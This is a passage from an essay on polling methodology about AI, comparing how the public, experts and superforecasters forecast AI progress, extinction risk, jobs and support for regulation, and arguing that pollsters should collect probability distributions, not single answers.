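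The effect of question format is large enough to change a headline, but the surveys are still useful for following opinion. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the researchers had clearly moved towards earlier dates. But someone comparing a fixed-year poll with a fixed-chance poll could easily have found a shift of the same size when opinion had not changed.

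Questions that give a probability and ask when it will be reached are hard to answer for people who doubt that the event will ever happen. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that machines will never do every task cannot truthfully say when the chance will reach 90 per cent, unless "never" is an option. The analysis can also hide this doubt. Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve on which the chance always approaches 100 per cent over time. If a researcher gave chances of 5, 8 and 10 per cent within 10, 20 and 50 years, perhaps because she thought the event unlikely ever to happen, the fitted curve would still treat it as certain to happen eventually.

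When most people expect a development sooner or later, a pollster can reasonably ask for the years by which it has a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of happening. For a disaster, the pollster should name the years and ask for the chance, because a person who puts it at 3 per cent by 2100 has no year to give for any of those higher chances.

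## What the public has said when asked for probabilities about AI

Most AI polls use questions with worded answers, but researchers have also been asking the American public for numbers since at least 2018. They have asked how likely an event is by a given year, by what year it will reach a given probability and, in the most ambitious project, for a range of values. Most of these numbers concern what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and only a few concern disasters.

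### Numbers about machines, words about extinction

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. They asked how likely it was that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answer for 2028 was 54 per cent. Because the question defined the event and named dates, researchers will be able to check in about two years whether it has happened. But 54 is close to 50, so some people may have meant "no idea", and everyone saw the same three periods, which may have influenced the answers.

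In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults on Prolific about extinction from AI and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the whole population. Its questions set limits of 10 and 50 years, but respondents still answered in words rather than numbers. An estimated 9 per cent of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked without a time limit, and 44 per cent said extinction by AI was at least somewhat likely. The time limits probably explain part of the difference, but Rethink Priorities also offered the answer "slightly likely", which suits people who see a small risk.

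Only one question in this part of the poll asked for a number. Respondents estimated what share of the population thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The question was meant to pick up fears that people are embarrassed to admit but may attribute to others. Rethink Priorities fitted a curve to the answers and estimated an average guess of 18 per cent and a median of 13 per cent, both above the 9 per cent of respondents who said they thought so themselves.

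This might mean that some people played down their own fears, but careless guessing is a simpler explanation. When the true share is 9 per cent, a guess can be at most 9 points too low but up to 91 points too high, so careless guesses will raise the average. Rethink Priorities could not distinguish between these explanations with its data. Only its later survey asked directly for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 15 per cent.

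### A standing panel

The richest source of numerical forecasts by lay people is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and its first three monthly surveys, which began in June 2025. In total, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public took part in these surveys.

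The institute found its public members on CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It invited about 2,600 people who had been especially engaged in its earlier projects, some of which had lasted several weeks. The first round brought in too few Republicans over 50 and too few people with no education beyond high school, so the institute recruited more of both. It then weighted the answers to match the American population by age, gender, race, income, education and party.

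Weighting can correct for having too few older Republicans in the panel, but it cannot make those who joined typical of their group. Everyone in the original group had already taken part in a demanding research project, which most people would not do for a few dollars. They are probably more comfortable with numbers and more interested in forecasting than the general public. That should reduce careless answers, but it makes the panel a poor guide to how an ordinary sample would handle the same questions.

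The questions are demanding. Each wave has five or six questions, and the median member of the public spent 29 minutes on a wave, compared with the 10 to 15 minutes that Pew Research Center aims for in its surveys. Members of the public receive $8 per wave, and experts about $167. Panel members can also win prizes for accuracy, which the institute awards using scoring rules, and for well-argued written explanations. According to Murphy and colleagues, earlier surveys of the public, including Zhang and Dafoe's, generally paid people only for taking part.

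The panel answers three kinds of question:

- Some ask for a chance, such as the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by given dates.
- Others ask for quantiles, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. For example, panel members gave three figures for the best score that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.
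- A few ask for a single best estimate.

Panel members see background information and past figures before they answer, which helps people who have never thought about a topic but also gives them a number to start from. They were told that generative AI assisted 2 per cent of American work hours in late 2024. A later version of the source put the share between 1.6 and 6.6 per cent, with a midpoint of 4.1. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 10 per cent. This is five times the figure they saw but only about two and a half times the later midpoint, so it is hard to tell whether they expected a fivefold rise or a level of 10 per cent.

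### Slower progress, with exceptions

The public usually expects AI to advance more slowly than experts do. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts, which came from 14 questions with several dates and percentiles each. The public predicted less progress than experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts and more in 21 per cent. In the remaining 9 per cent, the two groups did not differ significantly in statistical terms.

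Experts consistently predict faster progress than the public, but the gap is not enormous. In a randomly chosen pair of one expert and one member of the public, the expert will predict faster progress about 58 times in 100, ignoring ties. With more than a thousand people in one group and several hundred in the other, even a small difference is statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters were indistinguishable in 69 per cent of forecasts, but this does not necessarily mean they agreed more closely, because there were only 60 superforecasters and differences were therefore harder to detect.

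The table gives median forecasts from the first three waves and two later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the November and December 2025 wave, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

| Forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
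|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, end of 2030 | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| World capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 83 gigawatts | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
| Year by which three firms with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
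| Year in which AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

The public expects faster progress than the experts on some questions and slower progress on others. It expects more self-driving taxis than the superforecasters do, and it expects tiny, very valuable companies sooner than either group. Its median forecast was that AI-discovered drugs would make up 2.5 per cent of sales in 2027, compared with the experts' 1.6 per cent. For 2040, it expected a much smaller share than the experts did. Perhaps people who do not follow drug development find it hard to judge how slowly it starts and how far it could go.

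Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless or confused answers explained the differences. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. That makes carelessness a less likely explanation, though the panel had few careless members.

In one question, similar to the bin questions that economists use, panel members divided 100 points among levels of a "technological Richter scale", which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are a technology of the decade on this scale, electricity is a technology of the century, and the rise of humans is in the top category. In the first wave, the public gave an average chance of 43 per cent that AI would matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, and the experts gave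 63 per cent. The average chance that AI would reach at least the level of the printing press was 22 per cent among the public and 32 per cent among the experts.

The eighth wave repeated the question nine months later. Among people who had answered both times, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, but by only 0.07, to 7.25, for the public. Panel members may have seen the published results in the meantime, so some of the change could come from people moving their answers closer to one another's. The scale measures only how much AI will matter, so people who chose the top levels could have expected either a disaster or a golden age.

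When the institute asked in words about the next 20 years, 42 per cent of the public expected AI's overall impact on the United States to be positive, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters. The public therefore expects AI to change society less and to do less good. Pollsters cannot assume that the people most worried about AI are those who think it is advancing fastest.

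### Half uncertainty, half disagreement

Murphy and colleagues used the percentiles people gave to split the total variance into each person's own uncertainty and disagreement between people. Across the questions that allowed this, uncertainty accounted for 49 per cent of the variance for experts and disagreement for 51 per cent. A news report that gave only the experts' median would hide both the typical expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

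Among the public, uncertainty accounted for only 37 per cent. The forecasts for self-driving taxis show why this may not mean that lay people are overconfident. The public's median 25th and 75th percentiles were 5 and 20 per cent of trips, and the experts' were 8 and 35. The experts' range is nearly twice as wide in absolute terms, but in each group the upper figure is about four times the lower one, so the typical member of the public was about as unsure as the typical expert in proportional terms. The groups differed more in how widely their members' central forecasts varied. The middle half of the public's central forecasts ran from 5 to 29 per cent, nearly a sixfold range, while the experts' ran from 10 to 40.

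The share due to uncertainty also varies greatly with the subject. Karger and colleagues found that it was 85 per cent for the public's unemployment forecasts. Unemployment has a long and fairly stable history, which probably makes people's central forecasts more similar, whereas self-driving taxis made up about a quarter of one per cent of trips when the panel started.

The share of the experts' variance due to uncertainty also changes with the forecast date, but not always in the same direction. For AI-assisted work hours, it fell from 65 per cent for 2025 to 53 per cent for 2030. For AI-discovered drugs, it rose from 41 per cent for 2030 to 48 per cent for 2040. All these shares depend on the fitted curves, so Murphy and colleagues also publish the raw percentiles.

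### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Some of the panel's forecasts have already turned out to be too low, and others imply that progress will slow sharply. The public's median forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 was 50 per cent, while the experts' was 75 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the public expected a score of 90 or more. The forecasts covered the benchmark's easier tiers, on which the best score rose from about 1 per cent in June 2024 to 29 per cent in August 2025. The public's median therefore implies a further gain of only 21 points in more than five years.

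AI passed the public's forecast for software tasks, shown in the last row of the table, before the survey had closed. METR, a research group, estimates the longest software tasks that AI can complete at least 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. That figure was an hour and a half when the eighth wave began, and the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours. On 8 May, METR added an Anthropic model that reached three hours and six minutes.

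The public's answers to the two METR questions are also hard to reconcile. Going from one and a half hours to three by December means doubling in about eight months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours after another 1.4 doublings, around the end of 2027. But the public's median year was 2037, which implies that the next doubling would take more than seven years. The two medians may come from different people, and a few people may have expected progress to stall. But it seems more likely that "how long by December?" made people think about the recent trend, while "in what year?" made them think of the distant future.

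Experts, like lay people, underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their median forecast for the best score on a hard set of programming problems was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after that wave closed. These errors do not make the answers less useful as a record of what people believed, but people in other surveys erred in the opposite direction. German workers exaggerated their risk of losing their jobs, and many people may exaggerate very small chances of disaster. Correcting all the surveys for "public pessimism" would therefore make some answers less accurate.

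### Jobs and growth

Karger and colleagues asked the public about the economy in the most detail. Of the 1,395 members of the public they invited, 401 completed the survey, which took about eight hours on average. The pay was $30 at first and later $40. Unlike the panel, this group was not weighted to match the population, so its answers may not represent Americans in general.

The respondents first divided 100 points among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, according to how likely they thought a panel of experts was to eventually choose each description. The public's averages were 40.8, 41.0 and 18.1, and the economists' were 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0. Respondents then forecast economic growth and the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), once in general and again assuming rapid AI progress.

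| Median forecast for 2050 | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation, in general | 60% | 58.3% |
| Labour force participation, if AI progress is rapid | 57.7% | 55% |
| Annual economic growth, in general | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Annual economic growth, if AI progress is rapid | 4.5% | 3.5% |

The labour force participation rate was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025, and an ageing population would lower it even without AI. The public's forecast is a further 2.3 points lower if AI progress is rapid. This is hard to reconcile with the 76 per cent of Americans who told YouGov in April 2026 that they were concerned about AI replacing human jobs. But participation counts people looking for work, so someone who loses a job to a machine and spends two years applying for others does not lower the rate. People may also expect AI to destroy many jobs and create nearly as many. Neither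 a concern scale nor a forecast of participation alone can distinguish these views.

The public was the only group to expect care and service work to shrink as a share of the labour force if AI progress is rapid, from 46 per cent in 2025 to 42 per cent in 2050. The median economist expects it to grow to 57.1 per cent. The rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory, and lay people may have taken that description more literally than economists did.

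Collecting these forecasts took a lot of work, and pollsters could face the same difficulty. Karger and colleagues checked whether each person's general forecasts were consistent with their forecasts for rapid progress, and contacted people whose answers were inconsistent so that they could correct them. Even so, the published results for labour force participation use answers from only 226 to 268 of the 401 people.

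### Dates, and the chance of never

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience. They defined this as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. Fifty-nine per cent of the sample agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI systems, though the forecast itself was not about a disaster. Forecasts of subjective experience are even harder to verify than forecasts of extinction, because an AI system could have it without anyone being able to tell.

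The May 2024 survey used two versions of the question. In one, people gave separate chances that such a system already existed, that it would exist by 2034 and that it would exist by 2100. The medians were 5, 30 and 60 per cent. In the other, people gave the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the medians were 2030, 2050 and 2075.

These answers are not very consistent. In the first version, the chance is only 60 per cent in 2100, but in the second it reaches 90 per cent in 2075. A straight line between the first version's answers for 2034 and 2100 crosses 50 per cent in about 2078, whereas the second version gives 2050. AI researchers forecasting when machines could do every task also gave earlier dates if the question stated the chance and asked for the year.

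Answers to a separate question suggest why. Dreksler and colleagues asked for the chance that AI systems would *never* have subjective experience, and the public's median answer was 25 per cent. Someone who gives that answer thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that AI systems will ever have it, so they cannot name a year by which the chance reaches 90 per cent. The second version did not let people answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge may have made the forecasts too early and less reliable.

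They then fitted a continuous curve to each person's answers so that the two versions could be compared directly. The medians of the curves did not differ significantly between versions, or between the public and the 582 AI researchers who took the same survey. This is more reassuring than the raw answers, but people disagreed so much that a large difference could have gone undetected. In the first version, the standard deviation of the public's answers for 2100 was 36 points on a 100-point scale. The clearest disagreement between the public and the researchers was over "never", for which the researchers' median was only 10 per cent, and a survey that asked only for dates would have missed it.

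### Numbers sorted into bands

Two other surveys used probabilities but grouped them into ranges. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, led the discussion.

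Kestin and Soares asked attendees a question adapted from the survey of AI researchers, about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Attendees chose one of seven bands, from "under 5 per cent" to "above 95 per cent". Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its band and got an average of 50.5 per cent before the event and 56.9 per cent after it. The AI researchers typed in their own numbers in 2023, and their answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

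The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so its average is not a reliable estimate of public opinion. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised their answers. The 40 to 60 per cent band was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people who had no idea what the probability was. The lowest band, labelled "very unlikely or impossible", did not distinguish an answer of 4 per cent from one of 1 in 30 million.

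About an hour later, after hearing a talk, 33 per cent had moved to a higher band and 7 per cent to a lower one. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent moved up and none moved down, and their average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal and fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts, though only two of the experts moved. There was no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, if one talk can move newcomers by 12 points, their first answers were probably not settled beliefs.

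The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, the likelihood of harm from advanced AI developed without proper safeguards. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a presentation of the results by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports the answers only in five bands (0–20, 21–40 and so on), without the mean or median. Readers can therefore work out the average only to within about 10 points either way, and cannot distinguish an answer of 1 per cent from one of 20.

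Bryson Gillette also grouped people by how well they knew what AI can already do. In the highest-scoring group, 67 per cent thought harm very likely, compared with 30 per cent in the lowest-scoring group. The score partly measures awareness of the dangers, because one of the things people had to know to score well was that AI can deceive humans. The gap therefore may not show that knowing more about AI in general increases fear.

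### Which answers repeat

The best test of whether these numbers are stable is a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel in February 2026. The 706 members of the public who answered were recruited separately from the original sample, on the same website, and gave almost the same median forecasts. They gave rapid AI progress a median probability of 20 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in the original sample. Their median forecast for economic growth in 2030 was 2.5 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent, and for labour force participation it was 62 per cent in both samples.

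The panel was less sure of its forecasts than the original sample was. In the original sample, the median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth in 2030 were 1.0 and 3.9 per cent. In the panel they were 0.5 and 5.2 per cent, a range about 60 per cent wider. The questions were nearly the same, but the original survey was much longer and the researchers had asked some people to revise inconsistent answers, which may have narrowed the ranges. A pollster who compared the two surveys could easily have reported that the public had become less certain when opinion had not changed.

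Other patterns appear in more than one study. People give higher probabilities for later dates, and they usually expect slower progress in AI capabilities than experts do. They do not always differ from experts on other topics, such as economic growth and subjective experience. Lay people disagree widely with one another in every study that measured disagreement.

Answers about disasters vary widely. The typical chance given for extinction or something close to it was 1 in 30 million among the college graduates who completed "a 1-in-X chance", 15 per cent in Rethink Priorities' later survey, and between 40 and 60 per cent at Harvard. The surveys differed in their respondents, deadlines and conditions as well as their answer formats, but the same graduates had said 2 per cent when asked for a percentage. The surveys that asked for ranges did so for growth, taxis and test scores, where respondents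 could start from published figures. On catastrophe, each survey took a single answer per person, so none can show whether someone who chose 15 per cent was fairly sure of that figure or would have chosen 1 or 40 per cent just as readily.

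## What distributions would show that current polls cannot

Very different populations can produce the same headline. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people in each of three towns whether AI will cause a disaster with at least a million deaths before 2036. In each town, 53 people call it likely, so all three get the headline "53 per cent say AI disaster is likely". For simplicity, everyone uses "likely" for a chance of 55 per cent or more, because 55 per cent was the lower end of the word's usual range in the survey that Collins reported.

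- In the agreed town, 47 people put the chance at 54 per cent and 53 put it at 56.
- In the divided town, 47 people say 5 per cent and 53 say 95.
- In the baffled town, nobody has any idea. Forty-seven people write 50 and the other 53 write 55, perhaps because being asked about a disaster makes it sound slightly more probable.

| Town | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Share above 10% |
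|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 55.1% | 54% | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Divided | 52.7% | 5% | 95% | 95% | 53% |
| Baffled | 52.7% | 50% | 55% | 55% | 100% |

The towns' averages are within three points of one another, so replacing the headline with the mean would not help. The quartiles distinguish the divided town, but the agreed and baffled towns still look almost the same. The variance formula does not separate them either, because it attributes nearly all the variance in both towns to within-person uncertainty. To tell them apart, the pollster would have to let people answer with a range. People in the agreed town might then say 45 to 65, and people in the baffled town 0 to 100.

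Suppose each council proposes a safety programme, and anyone who puts the chance of disaster above 10 per cent thinks it worth the tax. In the agreed town, all 100 people support it. In the divided town, it passes by 53 to 47, and its opponents try to repeal it at the next election. That council might do better to spend the money finding out which side is right. In the baffled town, every answer is above 10 per cent, but the council can't count on anybody's support once the tax bills arrive.

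The next piece of news would also affect the towns differently. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident, and everyone thinks such an accident is three times as likely to happen if a disaster is coming as if one is not. By Bayes' rule, each person's odds (the probability of disaster divided by the probability of no disaster) should triple. In the agreed town, 54 and 56 per cent become 78 and 79, so the share saying "likely" rises from 53 to 100 per cent. In the divided town, 5 per cent becomes 14 and 95 becomes 98. The share saying "likely" stays at 53 per cent, but everyone's probability is now above 10 per cent, so the programme has unanimous support.

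Reassuring news of the same strength would cut everyone's odds by two-thirds. In the agreed town, the chances would fall to 28 and 30 per cent and the headline figure to zero, although all 100 people would still want the programme. People in the baffled town have no real odds to multiply, so their answers might jump to 90 per cent after the accident and drift back to 50 a month later.

### A middling forecast or a wide one

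In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 37 per cent felt "equally concerned and excited" about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar share, 35 per cent, who expected AI's good and bad effects on the United States over the next ten years to be equal. Anna, Ben and Clara, who are invented, could all give that answer for different reasons:

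| Long-run outcome of AI | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| On balance good | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| More or less neutral | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Extremely bad | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Anna thinks AI will not matter much. Ben expects either a golden age or a catastrophe, so he has far more reason than Anna to pay for safeguards. Clara is certain that AI will cure diseases and destroy privacy, and she thinks the two will cancel out. If a pollster asked them to divide points among overall outcomes, Ben's answer would differ clearly from the others, but Clara's would look like a more certain version of Anna's unless the pollster also asked about medicine and privacy separately.

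Americans' answers on particular subjects suggest many of them think like Clara. Annenberg found that 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, while 69 per cent expected a negative impact on personal privacy and data security. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and asked about risks and benefits to society separately. About 86 per cent called AI at least somewhat risky and 75 per cent at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 60 per cent said both. But "somewhat" was the most common answer to each question, and it could reflect either a considered forecast or the lack of a firm view. Some people surely think like Ben, since nearly two-thirds of AI researchers gave some chance to both extremes.

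### Probability, severity and party

Democrats and Republicans seem to agree more about the risks of AI than about what to do about them. Eom and colleagues found that 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans chose one of the top two answers on how risky AI will be for society. In the Annenberg survey, 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. But 80 per cent of Democrats and only 58 per cent of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

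Republicans may trust government regulation less. The parties may also have different harms in mind. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50 per cent of employed Democrats and 32 per cent of employed Republicans worried about losing work to AI. Or the parties may use the word "risky" for different beliefs. One voter might see a 30 per cent chance that AI will destroy a million jobs, and another a 3 per cent chance that it will destroy ten million. Each expects 300,000 lost jobs on average, and both might call AI "somewhat risky". If they divided 100 points among ranges of job losses, the difference would be obvious.

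Even a full distribution records only what people expect, not how bad they think those outcomes would be. Pollsters need another question for that, such as how much tax a person would pay to prevent a million job losses. If Democrats and Republicans gave the same distribution but named different taxes, they would differ in their values, or in their trust that the tax would work. Surveys can ask about likelihood and severity separately. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters rated society-wide risks from AI as both more likely and more damaging than AI experts did. The gap in concern that YouGov found between liberals and conservatives in September 2026 could come from different expectations, different views of how bad the outcomes would be, or both.

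### Likely, but not a priority

A quarter of voters thought extinction by AI likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. Lakshya Jain, director of political data at The Argument, and a colleague argue that this is because the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

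Other evidence also suggests that closeness matters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of Americans against new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between spring and summer, while their views of AI's impact on the country hardly changed. *The As-If Machine* (2026) measured how close two distant policy issues felt to people. A difference of one standard deviation in closeness was associated with a difference in attitudes of 0.42 standard deviations for science funding and 0.59 for satellite cybersecurity. These are correlations, and people may feel closer to an issue because they already care about it.

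Probabilities would help test two simpler explanations, that voters expect the disaster in the distant future or that they think politicians can't prevent it. To test the first, a pollster could ask for the chance of extinction by several dates, and might find that some voters answer 1 per cent for 2030 and 60 per cent for 2100. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters for a campaign group, found that 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, which fits the idea that many people see it as a problem for later. Blue Rose Research (2026) similarly concluded that voters worry about losing jobs to AI but don't see an immediate threat.

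To test the second explanation, the pollster could ask for the chance of disaster twice, once assuming strict international rules and once assuming none. Someone who answers 60 per cent both times has no reason to choose a candidate based on AI policy. If many people answered 20 per cent with the rules and 60 per cent without them, gave an early date and still left AI off their list, Jain's explanation would look much stronger.

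### A small shift for everyone or a large one for a few

The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares seems to show that a warning changes a minority of people's estimates by a large amount. After the talk, 61 per cent of the audience chose the same probability band as before, yet the average rose by 6.4 points.

But the middle bands were 20 points wide. If people's true answers were spread evenly within such bands and everyone moved up by 6.4 points, 32 per cent (6.4 ÷ 20) would have crossed into the next band, and the average of the midpoints would have risen by 6.4 points. In fact 33 per cent moved up, so the results fit a small shift for everyone almost as well as a large one for a third of the audience. A uniform shift can't fully explain the results, because 7 per cent moved down and newcomers moved much more than self-described experts. If people had typed exact numbers, Kestin and Soares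 could have measured how far each person moved.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, in which 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a less positive view of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result for fears of losing control over AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues analysed average changes, which cannot distinguish a slight change in most readers from a large one in a few, but they have published the individual answers, so anyone could check which occurred.

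To predict what happens after a warning, it matters whether everyone's estimate rises a little or a few people's estimates rise a lot. If everyone's estimate rises by six points, the share of people who answer "likely" may jump or stay the same, depending on how many were just below the point where they would choose that word. If a few people's estimates rise by forty points, that share may barely change, but those few may start to organise and protest.

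### What the average hid in 2020

In one well-documented case from economics, an average was misleading but distributions were not. *How Economic Crises Affect Inflation Beliefs* (Armantier, Koşar and colleagues, 2020) uses the New York Fed's household survey from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Each month's respondents answer on different days, so the economists could follow beliefs almost daily.

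In the two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, the average household's inflation forecast for the coming year did not change significantly. From late March it was only about half a percentage point above its earlier level, which was not unprecedented. Households' uncertainty about their own forecasts rose immediately by at least a full percentage point, to its highest level since the survey began in 2013. Disagreement among households also rose to a record.

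The average hardly moved because people's expectations shifted in opposite directions. Between the end of February and the end of March, the share who expected prices to fall over the next year rose from less than 10 per cent to more than 20. The share who expected inflation above 4 per cent rose from 22 to almost 45 per cent. Some households apparently thought shortages would push prices up, and others that weak demand would pull them down.

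The extra uncertainty was also linked to how much people saved. In June the survey asked how they had used the stimulus cheques that the government had sent to most households. Each percentage-point rise in a person's uncertainty since February went with saving about 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points more of the cheque. This held after Armantier and colleagues allowed for job losses, falls in income and attitudes to financial risk. Changes in people's expected rate of inflation had no detectable effect, so a survey that collected only best guesses would have missed the belief that predicted saving.

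The link between uncertainty and saving does not prove that uncertainty caused the saving, since a frightened person might both spread points over more bins and put money aside. The New York Fed's bins also exaggerate how uncertain people are, but they were the same before and after March, so they can't easily explain a sudden jump in uncertainty.

Armantier and colleagues could not make the same comparison for the recession of 2007 to 2009 because the University of Michigan's survey had asked only for best guesses, from which they could calculate disagreement but not uncertainty. Polls on AI may be leaving a similar gap. After the warnings from AI executives in September 2026, Quinnipiac found almost the same share of people expecting more harm than good from AI as it had in March. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps some people became much more frightened while others decided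 the warnings were hype, and the two shifts cancelled out.

### Stated risk and support for regulation

People who rate AI as riskier also want more regulation of it. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. They measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements, including "AI is likely to cause human extinction". After controlling for demographics and for trust in government, AI companies and AI itself, each standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down and 0.59 more for banning advanced forms of it. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation in policy views it explained from 20–28 per cent to 46 per cent.

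Some of this link may be an artefact. Respondents rated most of the risk and policy statements on the same agreement scale, so agreement bias could raise both scores. The four statements also mix extinction with personal harm, so the index cannot show how much fear of extinction contributes.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided the first problem by making people choose. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between two invented regulatory proposals at a time. People picked proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, and also among those who thought its consequences were unpredictable. Perceived unpredictability is the closest measure of within-person uncertainty in these surveys, so uncertainty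 about AI may affect people's policy views, much as uncertainty about inflation was associated with their saving.

Support for regulation also varies with opinions about existing law. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), 93.4 per cent of people who thought current rules were not strict enough supported legal requirements for AI, but so did 72.9 per cent of those who thought the rules were too strict. When nearly everyone wants some regulation, there is little variation for perceived risk to explain, so harder choices are more informative. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63 per cent preferred an outright ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21 per cent preferred a ban to mandatory standards. Those 21 per cent may think disaster more likely than other people do, or may just doubt that companies would obey the standards.

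None of these surveys asked for a probability, so they cannot show how support changes as the stated chance rises. Support might start at 1 per cent, climb steadily or jump near 50 per cent. The 10 per cent threshold in the three towns is only a guess. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since someone who dislikes technology companies may want them regulated and call their products dangerous for that reason.

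### Whether the beliefs exist

This assumes that people have a probability in mind before the pollster asks. Political scientists have doubted that people always hold opinions in this way since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about training AI systems on people's ratings, reviews this work on "non-attitudes". People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Their answers change over time, have little connection with related opinions and do not predict behaviour. Even well-informed people can lack a view on a question they have never considered.

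The chance of a catastrophe from AI is an obvious candidate for a question that asks for a distribution. The same graduates gave answers that differed by a factor of 600,000 when the question was asked in two formats, and one evening's talk raised newcomers' estimates by 12 points. Even in the Harvard audience, most of whom had already heard at least a moderate amount about AI risk, only 17 per cent were very or completely confident in their first answer. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, thinks opinion on AI is still forming and none of it is stable.

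The Annenberg data suggest that this goes too far. Of the people interviewed in spring 2026, 1,241 answered again in the summer. The correlation between their two answers on AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation for how often they used AI, a fact about their own lives, was 0.66. So most people were not answering at random. But the 0.64 figure leaves out about 150 people, presumably those who were unsure at least once, who are the most likely to have no opinion.

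Correlation is also the wrong test for populations whose answers are nearly identical. In the town where every answer is 54 or 56, the correlation would be low if a few people changed their answers by two points, even though opinion had hardly moved. The average size of people's changes would be a better measure there.

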